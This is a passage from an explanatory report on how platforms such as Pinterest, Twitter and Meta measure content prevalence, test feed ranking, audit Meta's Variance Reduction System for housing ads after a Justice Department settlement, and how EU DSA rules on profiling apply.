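Pinterest applies this to about 100 experiments a day. In one, it tested a filter that removed posts with high scores in a certain category. Direct labelling showed prevalence falling from 3.61% to 2.91%, while the cheaper method showed a larger drop, from 3.81% to 2.78%. For a second category, the cheaper method again showed a larger drop than direct labelling, to 0.87%. Xu and colleagues say that all the cheaper method's estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals from direct labelling, but the 0.87% estimate is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

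A likely reason for the larger drops is that the filter acted on the same scores that Pinterest used to measure its effect. If a model mistakenly gives some posts low scores, the filter leaves them in and the estimate doesn't reflect the error. Periodic checks against direct labelling are therefore essential. In about 300 such checks, the cheap method's interval contained the directly measured value 92% of the time.

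Small effects are even harder to detect. In another test, direct labelling found 3.83% in one group and 3.67% in the other, a difference that could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.31). The cheaper method could compare the groups every day, and the second group was consistently lower, by about 4% on average. If a change had no effect, either group would be equally likely to be lower on any given day, and the same group would be lower ten days in a row only about once in 500 tries.

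But the days aren't independent, because the same people stay in each group. If one group contained more fans of a topic by chance, that group would see more of the topic every day. Xu and colleagues tried the method on an experiment that should have had no effect, and they correctly found none. That is reassuring, but one experiment can't show how often the method raises a false alarm.

Guardrails can protect a company's revenue as well as its users. According to a Meta document from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. If it did work as a limit, the team couldn't launch a measure that exceeded it, even if a well-run test showed that the measure greatly reduced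 fraud.

### Who considers the risks that nobody measures?

A test shows how a change affects only the metrics being measured, so companies also ask staff to consider its other possible effects before release. At Meta, these reviews cover risks such as those to privacy and minors. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported that the company wanted to automate up to 90% of them. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch.

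Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex ones. NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews.

Automating routine reviews could leave people more time for difficult ones. But someone must still decide which reviews are routine, and if a questionnaire is used, that decision depends on what the product team thinks to mention. An engineer who proposed a higher weight on replies might honestly describe it as a small adjustment to an existing feature. A reviewer who remembered that angry replies had spread provocative posts on X would ask more questions. NPR's account doesn't include error rates for either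 kind of review, so readers can't compare how many risks the automated system and human reviewers miss.

### Holdout groups

A series of launch tests can miss a gradual decline. If 50 changes each raise the prevalence of harassment by 0.5%, each increase is too small for Pinterest's daily samples to detect, but together they raise it by 28% (1.005⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28). To measure the combined effect, a company can use a holdout group, a random set of users who are kept on an older or simpler version and compared with everyone else.

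Twitter created one of the largest holdout groups in 2016, when it introduced personalised ranking. It left a random 1% of users on a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Four years later this group still had nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used it to study posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. They compared the holdout group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed:

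amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of holdout users who saw them) − 1

At 0%, ranking makes no difference to how many people a party reaches. At 100%, it doubles the number.

All the parties studied gained from ranking, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than the largest on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany wasn't statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

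The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach ten people without ranking, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each member's reach to twenty. If both reach the same twenty people, the party as a whole still reaches twenty, so its amplification is 0%. If they reach different people, the party reaches forty and its amplification is 100%.

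The holdout couldn't show the cause. The software might have favoured some feature of the posts, or the parties might have used Twitter differently. People in the holdout group also saw posts that others had shared after finding them in ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so the real effects were probably larger than measured. Twitter had also been using the holdout to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing.

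These figures describe Twitter in 2020 and are little guide to X today. But the study shows why a permanent holdout is valuable. Twitter set it up to judge personalised ranking in general, and years later researchers used it to answer a political question. They could not have done so if the company had ended the experiment once ranking proved popular.

### The 2020 election experiments

The most ambitious tests of feed ranking took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta ran them with outside academics. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics chose the questions. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it couldn't censor the findings.

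The best-known experiment is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left others on the usual ranked feed. Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

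Two other experiments on Facebook had similar results:

- One removed posts that friends, groups or pages had reshared. People saw less political news, but their polarisation didn't measurably change.
- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes how researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

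These results count against the idea that changing the feed for a few months changes people's politics. They provide much less evidence about the effect of using a ranked feed for ten years. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short. The participants also weren't typical users. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation to the reshares experiment took part, and its control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US.

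Almost every test that changes the feed for only some users also misses how the algorithm affects what gets posted. Politicians and publishers learn what the algorithm rewards and write accordingly. If ranking encourages angrier posts, people who switch to a chronological feed will still see them, because the accounts they follow are still writing for the ranked feed that everyone else uses. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about Guess and colleagues' experiment. To detect such an effect, a company would have to change the feed for a whole country or community and compare it with a similar one.

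A more specific criticism is that the paper didn't report 63 temporary emergency changes Meta made after the election. These changes, made partly to reduce the visibility of false claims of voter fraud, altered the ranked feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election.

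Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 units for every 100. Without the emergency measures, which cut this content by 24%, the ranked feed would have had about 78 units (59.1 ÷ 0.76), a gap of about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures didn't cover the whole experiment. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the measures may explain a considerable part of the reported difference. They think some of the experiment's other results might also have been different with an ordinary feed, but their criticism doesn't show that its findings on polarisation were wrong.

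According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but criticised how Meta set the agenda. The academics had the right to publish whatever they found, but Meta could change the baseline they were comparing new feeds with during the experiment. A dated log of major ranking changes would have let them account for those changes.

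### What good numbers can hide

Prevalence measures only harmful content that breaks a written rule. In 2024 police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% violated company policy. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Even a perfectly accurate estimate of prevalence under that policy would have left out more than three-quarters of these scams. Ana's 720 exercise and diet videos would also add nothing to prevalence, because each video is acceptable on its own.

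Prevalence also doesn't measure how the harm is distributed. A thousand views of violent videos count the same whether a thousand people each see one video or ten teenagers each see a hundred. Meta's metric rests on the assumption that harm is proportional to views, which is least plausible when repetition makes the harm worse. Scam ads may be concentrated in this way too, since, according to Meta's documents, people who click on them are likely to be shown more. Dobi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. That would distinguish the two cases, but it would count a teenager who saw a hundred violent videos the same as one who saw a single video. A company would also need to report how many violations its most exposed users see.

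A global sample contains few cases from small groups. If a country accounts for 0.5% of impressions, a sample of 768,000 includes about 3,840 from that country, and at a prevalence of 0.05% only about two would be violations. Harassment there could double without anyone noticing. Pinterest's shortcut for experiments has a related problem because it relies on a given score meaning the same thing everywhere. Xu and colleagues warn that the same score for AI-generated images may imply a different true rate among art posts than among home décor. The remedy is to take larger samples from small groups, but someone has to decide in advance which groups to sample more heavily.

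The same system can look excellent or mediocre depending on the denominator. Meta said in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Meta's next report put the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at around 91%, which means about one action in eleven was a mistake, if precision has its usual meaning. The figures cover different periods, but both could be accurate because the first denominator includes all the posts Meta never acted on.

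Outsiders can rarely check such figures because the company holds the data. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so its researchers mainly report relative changes. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Facebook, 2019) announced the findings of an outside group that had received confidential details of the company's sampling and labelling. This is better than no check, but readers still have to trust a group whose evidence they can't see.

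When outsiders use a public tool to make their own estimates, the company may try to influence the results. Japanese regulators judged Meta's progress on scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. According to documents that Reuters obtained, Meta staff worked out which names and keywords people in Japan were using to find scam ads there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Stone replied that the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms, so there were fewer scams. That is true of the ads staff found, but after they had cleaned up those searches, the results no longer indicated how common scams were among Meta's other ads. Regulators could have avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of ads themselves.

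Good monitoring doesn't guarantee action either. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hadn't ordered its closure.

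### Does checking a sample improve decisions?

Some of the best evidence comes from a very different system, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals by veterans who were refused benefits. For nearly fifteen years the board randomly selected 5% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of lawyers. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before issuing it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 cases. Because selection was random, they could compare reviewed cases with similar unreviewed ones.

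The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed the board's decisions or how often a court reversed them. The researchers think this was probably because of how the board used the results. The board measured its performance by the accuracy rate from these same reviews, so every error the team recorded made the board look worse, and finding and correcting mistakes conflicted with meeting the accuracy target.

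A platform whose managers have promised to reduce prevalence could face the same conflict. If labellers read the rules narrowly, measured prevalence falls, though users see the same content as before. One precaution is to have the labellers report to someone who isn't judged by the result.

The comparison shows whether review improved the selected cases, but it can't detect an improvement that reached all cases equally, for example because judges learned from the errors the team found. This limits its value as evidence about platforms, where the purpose of sampling is that wider improvement, because correcting the few hundred violations among 768,000 labelled impressions would make no noticeable difference to users.

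## A limit built into ad delivery: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) corrects skewed audiences for US housing ads within the ad auction. While an ad is running, the system measures who is seeing it and changes the bids to bring that audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Meta and the US government agreed in advance how large a gap is acceptable and how many ads must stay within it, and nobody reviews individual impressions.

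### How the settlement came about

Reuters (2022) reported that Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016. Some early complaints concerned targeting, because advertisers could exclude users by race. *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* describes a series of lawsuits by the American Civil Liberties Union and other civil rights groups. Facebook settled with one such group, the National Fair Housing Alliance, in 2019. But a later outside audit found demographic bias in Facebook's Special Ad Audience tool, which found users who resembled people an advertiser already knew. If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, similar users may be mostly white too, even if the software never uses race.

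According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, the federal case began when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened a complaint on its own initiative. HUD investigated, charged Meta with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The court approved the settlement on 27 June. The Justice Department alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target users by characteristics such as race and sex, and that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on such characteristics.

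Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The more important terms required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics, and to reduce the skew in delivery. Limits on targeting could not meet the last requirement, because delivery can differ between groups even without such options, as Meta (2023) acknowledged.

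### From a gap in the audience to a different bid

VRS starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For each demographic group, it calculates

eligible ratio = ad impressions the group received in the past 30 days ÷ ad impressions the whole eligible audience received in the past 30 days

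These impressions include ads from every advertiser, so people who use the apps heavily count for more. Suppose a landlord targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If the men saw 200 ads each last month and the women saw 300 each, the eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women. Counting impressions is partly reasonable, because Meta can't show an ad to people who don't open the app, but it also ties the standard to Meta's earlier delivery. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the goal should be independent of past results.

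The delivery ratio is the share of this particular ad's impressions that went to the group. The delivery variance is then half the sum of the gaps:

delivery variance = ½ × sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| over all groups

If the eligible ratio is 50:50 and the ad's impressions went 40% to men and 60% to women, the delivery variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

So 10% of the impressions would have to go to men instead of women for the two mixes to match. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice, as missing among men and as surplus among women. For race, the formula uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

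Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta doesn't keep a record of their race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which produces a probability for each group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group passes 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people without a group.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to tend to make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the method puts 20% of each into the other. If an ad's actual impressions split 60:40, Meta would measure the first group's share as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so a 10-point difference from an even split would look like 6 points.

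Meta also adds random noise to its counts for each racial group, so that nobody can work out a single user's estimated race from the totals. For Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), Meta processed the same data for a set of invented ads 30 times, and the noise made one ad's variance range from 2.9% to 26.3%.

On average, the noise raised the measured variance of these ads from 5.0% to 6.7%. Variance can't fall below zero, so if the two mixes match exactly, any random error looks like a gap. The noise usually makes Meta's results look worse than they are, while errors in estimating race can make them look better. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) notes an exception for ads with few impressions, where noise can lower the variance because Meta doesn't let a noisy count drop below zero.

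Once VRS has a measurement, a machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer. The multiplier goes into the auction formula from earlier:

total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The job ad that lost the auction for Ana could instead have been an ad for a flat, with the same numbers. If too few women had seen it, VRS could raise the bid for Ana by half. The ad's total value would then be 4 × 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07, which beats the running-shoe ad's 0.065, so Ana would see the flat ad. If VRS halved the bid for Ben, the flat ad would still win his auction by 0.05 to 0.035. VRS would have to cut that bid to less than a third of its original value to keep the ad from him.

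The model doesn't receive Ana's gender or race. It uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of her as a user, and it was trained on past data to choose the adjustment most likely to reduce the gap. For this to work, the summary must contain some indirect information about the group she belongs to. The landlord never learns that VRS changed the bids or what the changes cost.

### How much skew the targets allow

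The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the numbers in January 2023. The main measure is coverage, the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose delivery variance is within a limit. The targets rose in stages, with the final ones due by the end of 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse reported the following:

| Limit on delivery variance | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
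|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets are slightly lower when they include ads with as few as 300 impressions, and they don't cover ads with fewer. One good reason for this leniency is that chance can skew the split more when an ad has fewer impressions. If a fair coin toss decided whether each of 300 impressions went to a man or a woman, only about 92% of ads would be within 5 points of an even split. With 1,000 impressions, nearly all would be.

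But the limits are in percentage points, so an ad can meet them even if a small group loses most of its expected share. If Black users account for 12% of eligible impressions but get only 2% of an ad's impressions, and white users get the difference, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The ad meets the 10% limit, although Black users get only a sixth of the expected number of impressions. The targets also set no upper limit on variance for the 19% of ads allowed to exceed 10%.

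### What the reviewer could check

The settlement required an outside reviewer to verify Meta's figures. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, which it pays, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse confirmed compliance in all five reports that the department lists, the last from October 2024.

For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta sent Guidehouse a coded identifier, the eligible audience's past impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse put these counts into the same formula. In both its first and its fifth report, its coverage figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures. The match shows that Meta did the last step of the calculation correctly, but not that the counts were right, because both companies used the same ones.

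Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the earlier steps with invented users and ads, and compared Meta's processing with its own. It found that Meta samples the eligible audience at random and that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race. It accepted the threshold because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

The fifth report also describes some problems in the real data. Meta tries to sample 6,000 users when it measures an eligible audience, but some samples were much smaller. Meta also left out some impressions, for example when it didn't know a user's gender. Guidehouse calculated that even the largest possible effect of these problems was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

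These checks were useful, but they couldn't establish who had seen the ads. Imana and colleagues, whose 2025 evaluation is the first independent test of VRS, point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal systems, ran no test ads of its own and received no information about costs. Even if Guidehouse had run test ads, Meta could have blamed any discrepancy on the noise.

They also write that Meta didn't tell the reviewer how strong the noise was. They may be mistaken, since according to Guidehouse's fifth report, the noise settings are in the January 2023 agreement. On paper, the reviewer's powers were fairly broad. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes about what this included.

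### The same ad with and without VRS

To measure what VRS does, Imana and colleagues had to compare ads with and without it. They couldn't switch it off for a real housing ad, because Meta requires advertisers to declare such ads. So they used ads for other things and declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which turned VRS on.

They chose six ads. One was for a hair product and likely to skew towards Black women, and one was for golf and likely to skew towards white men. The others were for two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

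The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, as in the earlier experiments that found skewed delivery. Each had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies of an ad went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but they might then face different rival advertisers. The researchers tested race and gender separately and repeated each test on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

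Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction, since it was below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads even without VRS.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratio Meta used, so they estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because these ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate is close to the result of a separate check, in which about 43% of the people Meta matched from the voter lists to real accounts were Black. The finding that VRS reduces variance therefore looks sound.

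On average, the copy with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. A landlord whose $20 would have reached 1,000 people would now reach about 900. This is likely because VRS bids more for people who are harder to win, so the same budget runs out sooner. The campaigns were small and lasted one day, and VRS took a few hours to have any effect, so reach and cost could change by a different amount in a longer campaign.

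Many people would accept a 12% higher cost if it gave a group that had been missing out a fair chance to see housing ads. The increase is harder to defend if that group sees no more ads than before, or if Meta could have achieved the same balance for less money.

VRS also seems to do much less for job and credit ads. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had extended it to both in the US. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair product ad in different ways:

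| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The copies that ran as employment and credit ads still had a variance above 10% when measured against the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. The test used only one ad, so it can't show how VRS handles job ads in general. But the settlement's targets apply only to housing, and Meta hasn't published any for the other categories. The employer whose ad reached Ben but not Ana might get little help from VRS.

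### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues also criticise the terms of the settlement, because Meta could meet every target without telling more people about a home.

One problem is that the formula counts impressions, not people. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50:50, and Meta shows an ad for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Each group receives 100 impressions, so the variance is zero, even though the ad has reached 100 men and only one woman. This example shows what the formula allows, but the researchers don't claim that Meta does it. They recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

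Every ad also counts equally towards coverage, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta may let 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions exceed the 10% limit for race, and the settlement doesn't restrict which ones. The researchers examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. A random 19% of these ads would account for about 19% of their 1.3 billion impressions, but the largest 19% accounted for 78.9%. Under the stricter 5% limit, Meta may exempt 39% of ads, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

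This calculation shows how big the loophole is, but it doesn't show that Meta uses it. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ads. Setting separate targets for small and large campaigns would easily close the loophole. Guidehouse could also check whether Meta uses it, since Meta's reports include each ad's impressions and variance.

The most serious criticism concerns levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less, without giving the other group more. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, each of them once, when the eligible ratio is 50:50. The formula treats the following two corrections as equally good:

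| | Women reached | Men reached | Total | Delivery variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Some impressions move from women to men | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Both groups see the ad less | 380 | 380 | 760 | 0% |

Imana and colleagues found signs of this in the six pairs of tests with the hair product ad. In all three pairs by gender and one of the three by race, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. In another pair by race, one group saw much less of the ad, and the other didn't see correspondingly more.

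Six small tests with one ad are not much evidence. The ad's delivery also naturally skewed towards Black women, whereas the settlement arose from fears that minorities and women were missing out on such ads. VRS might work differently when an ad for a flat reaches mostly white users. Still, the loss of reach across all 36 pairs points in the same direction. The researchers suggest requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta share the cost with advertisers.

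Ebadolahi, whose explainer draws on the same evaluation, adds that VRS covers only race and gender, not other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as disability and national origin. It also doesn't check combinations of characteristics. In an audience split evenly by race and gender, an ad with half its impressions going to Black men and half to white women would be balanced on both measures, even though no Black woman had seen it.

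### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether the loss of reach was inevitable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split an ad's $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more people, and so cost less per person, in the great majority of tests for each group compared (Black, white, male and female users). The paper doesn't report an average gain, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. But if such a simple method can reach more people in every group, the higher cost of VRS comes at least partly from how Meta designed it and is not an unavoidable consequence of fairness.

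The method probably does well because Meta's software can look for the cheapest and most interested viewers within each group, without having to outbid other advertisers for particular people to correct an existing imbalance. A landlord could also understand it easily, because each group gets a fixed share of the ad budget.

Splitting a budget equally between groups doesn't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. An equal split also suited these audiences because the researchers had balanced them, but a real campaign would have to divide the money according to its eligible audience. Splitting by more characteristics makes each share tiny. Two genders and the settlement's four racial groups already make eight campaigns with $2.50 each.

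Landlords couldn't do this themselves, because they don't know their audience's race and Meta doesn't allow them to target housing ads by gender. Meta would have to do it using its estimates of race, which would have the same errors as in VRS. Meta would also be openly allocating money by race, which could raise legal questions. Imana and colleagues present the method as proof that something better than VRS is possible, not as a finished replacement.

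### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. By early October 2026, neither Meta nor the Justice Department appeared to have announced whether VRS was still running or its targets still applied. Meta could keep VRS voluntarily, just as it chose to use it for job and credit ads, but advertisers and users have no obvious way to find out whether it has.

Public updates had stopped long before that. Meta promised in December 2023 to post further reviews on its web page about VRS, but by July 2026 it hadn't updated the page again. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from January 2025, and the latest published coverage figures are for August 2024. Reviews were due every four months, so about five more should have followed before oversight ended. Guidehouse may have completed them without anyone publishing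 the results.

The federal government has moved away from the kind of case that produced VRS. In 2024, HUD issued guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to housing ads on digital platforms. National Mortgage News' *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising* quoted a HUD official saying the law applied even when algorithms carried out the advertising. HUD has since withdrawn the guidance. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD published the withdrawal in April 2026 but made it effective retroactively from September 2025.

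In January 2026, HUD also proposed repealing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the standards to the courts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains. Disparate impact claims challenge a policy for its unequal effects and don't require proof of intent. HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In July 2026, HUD announced that it was withdrawing thirteen more documents, including a 1990 agreement with the Justice Department on enforcing the Fair Housing Act, as the NLIHC's *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* reports. The Meta case had depended on cooperation between HUD and the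 Justice Department.

A focus on intent makes a similar federal case less likely, because ad delivery can become skewed without anyone intending it. Such a case is still possible, since the 2022 complaint also alleged that Meta's algorithms used information about race and sex, which a prosecutor might present as intentional.

The Fair Housing Act hasn't changed. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, notes that courts still recognise disparate impact claims under it, regardless of HUD's regulations. Civil rights groups could therefore sue Meta again over housing ads. Without newer compliance reports, they would probably have to start by buying test ads, as the researchers did.

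## Rules on data, design and defaults

The Variance Reduction System grew out of one lawsuit about one kind of ad. Lawmakers can also set rules that apply to every decision a platform makes. Such rules restrict the data its software may use, require certain options or default settings, or oblige the company to deal with the risks of its design. Nobody has to look at Ana's feed to enforce them. What an enforcer does have to prove differs greatly from rule to rule, as the DSA shows:

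| Rule in the DSA | Platforms covered | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(3): no ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data | All except small businesses | The platform used sensitive data to choose who saw an ad |
| Article 28(2): no ads that rely on profiling for minors | All except small businesses | The platform showed such an ad to a user it was reasonably certain was a minor |
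| Article 38: a feed without profiling | Very large platforms | The option is missing, or it relies on profiling after all |
| Articles 34 and 35: assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large platforms | The assessment was inadequate, or the measures weren't reasonable, proportionate and effective |

### Data that ads may not use

Sensitive data means the categories singled out by the GDPR, such as health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The GDPR often lets a company use such data if the person explicitly consents, but Article 26(3) has no such exception. The ban applies to the platform that shows the ad, so it covers delivery as well as targeting. A clinic can't ask the platform to target people with diabetes, and the platform can't use health data to find them itself. The clinic can still advertise next to a video about diabetes, because that placement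 depends on the video and not on a profile of the viewer.

Gender isn't on the list, so the ban in Article 26(3) doesn't cover the job ad that went to Ben instead of Ana. The ban also applies only to ads, so it doesn't stop a video feed from responding to signs of an eating disorder by showing more diet videos, though the GDPR's limits on health data may.

Few people tell a platform about their illnesses, but their behaviour can reveal them. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 people in a city who follow pages about insulin pumps have diabetes. An advertiser who targets these followers reaches an audience that is 80% diabetic, although the platform never recorded a diagnosis. European law probably treats the data on who follows these pages as sensitive. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their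 sexual orientation, and that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself.

An inspector could spot the insulin pumps from the category's name. Ad delivery is harder to inspect because the model uses a numerical summary of each user, with no entry labelled "diabetes". The summary can still carry that information indirectly, as with race and gender in Meta's VRS. To prove a breach, an enforcer might have to show that otherwise similar people with and without an illness get different ads. The company could reply that its model predicts clicks, not illnesses, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as using health data.

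A strict reading of Article 26(3) would also make it harder to correct skewed ads. VRS does this for housing ads using estimates of race. A platform that did the same in Europe would be using sensitive data to decide who sees an ad, which the article arguably prohibits even when the purpose is fairness. Measuring the skew without acting on it would be easier to defend.

The ban on profiled ads for minors applies only if the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and the DSA doesn't oblige it to collect more data to find out. A 15-year-old who enters a false date of birth may therefore keep getting profiled ads, and a company that earns money from them has little reason to check. However, Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors call for platforms to check ages. The next section covers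 the auditors and researchers who examine whether platforms obey the two ad rules.

### A feed without profiling

An inspector can test compliance with Article 38 using two accounts that have very different histories. If both switch to the feed without profiling in the same place at the same time, and one still gets diet videos while the other gets football, the feed is probably still using their histories.

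The article doesn't require this feed to be the default or to be enjoyable. TikTok announced in 2023 that its version would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* reports that an EU official told POLITICO that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) repeats the figure from the same POLITICO report, so the figure rests on one unnamed official. If it applies to TikTok's 170 million users in the EU, about 340,000 people there have chosen this feed.

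Such a low figure could mean that people prefer a personalised feed, that they don't know they have a choice, or that they tried the alternative and found it dull. A company could find out by giving a random group of new users the unprofiled feed as their default and seeing how many switch back. The election experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggest that many would, since a chronological feed cut the time people spent there, though spending less time there doesn't necessarily mean they were less satisfied. The chronological feed also raised the share of untrustworthy content, so removing profiling doesn't necessarily make a feed safer.

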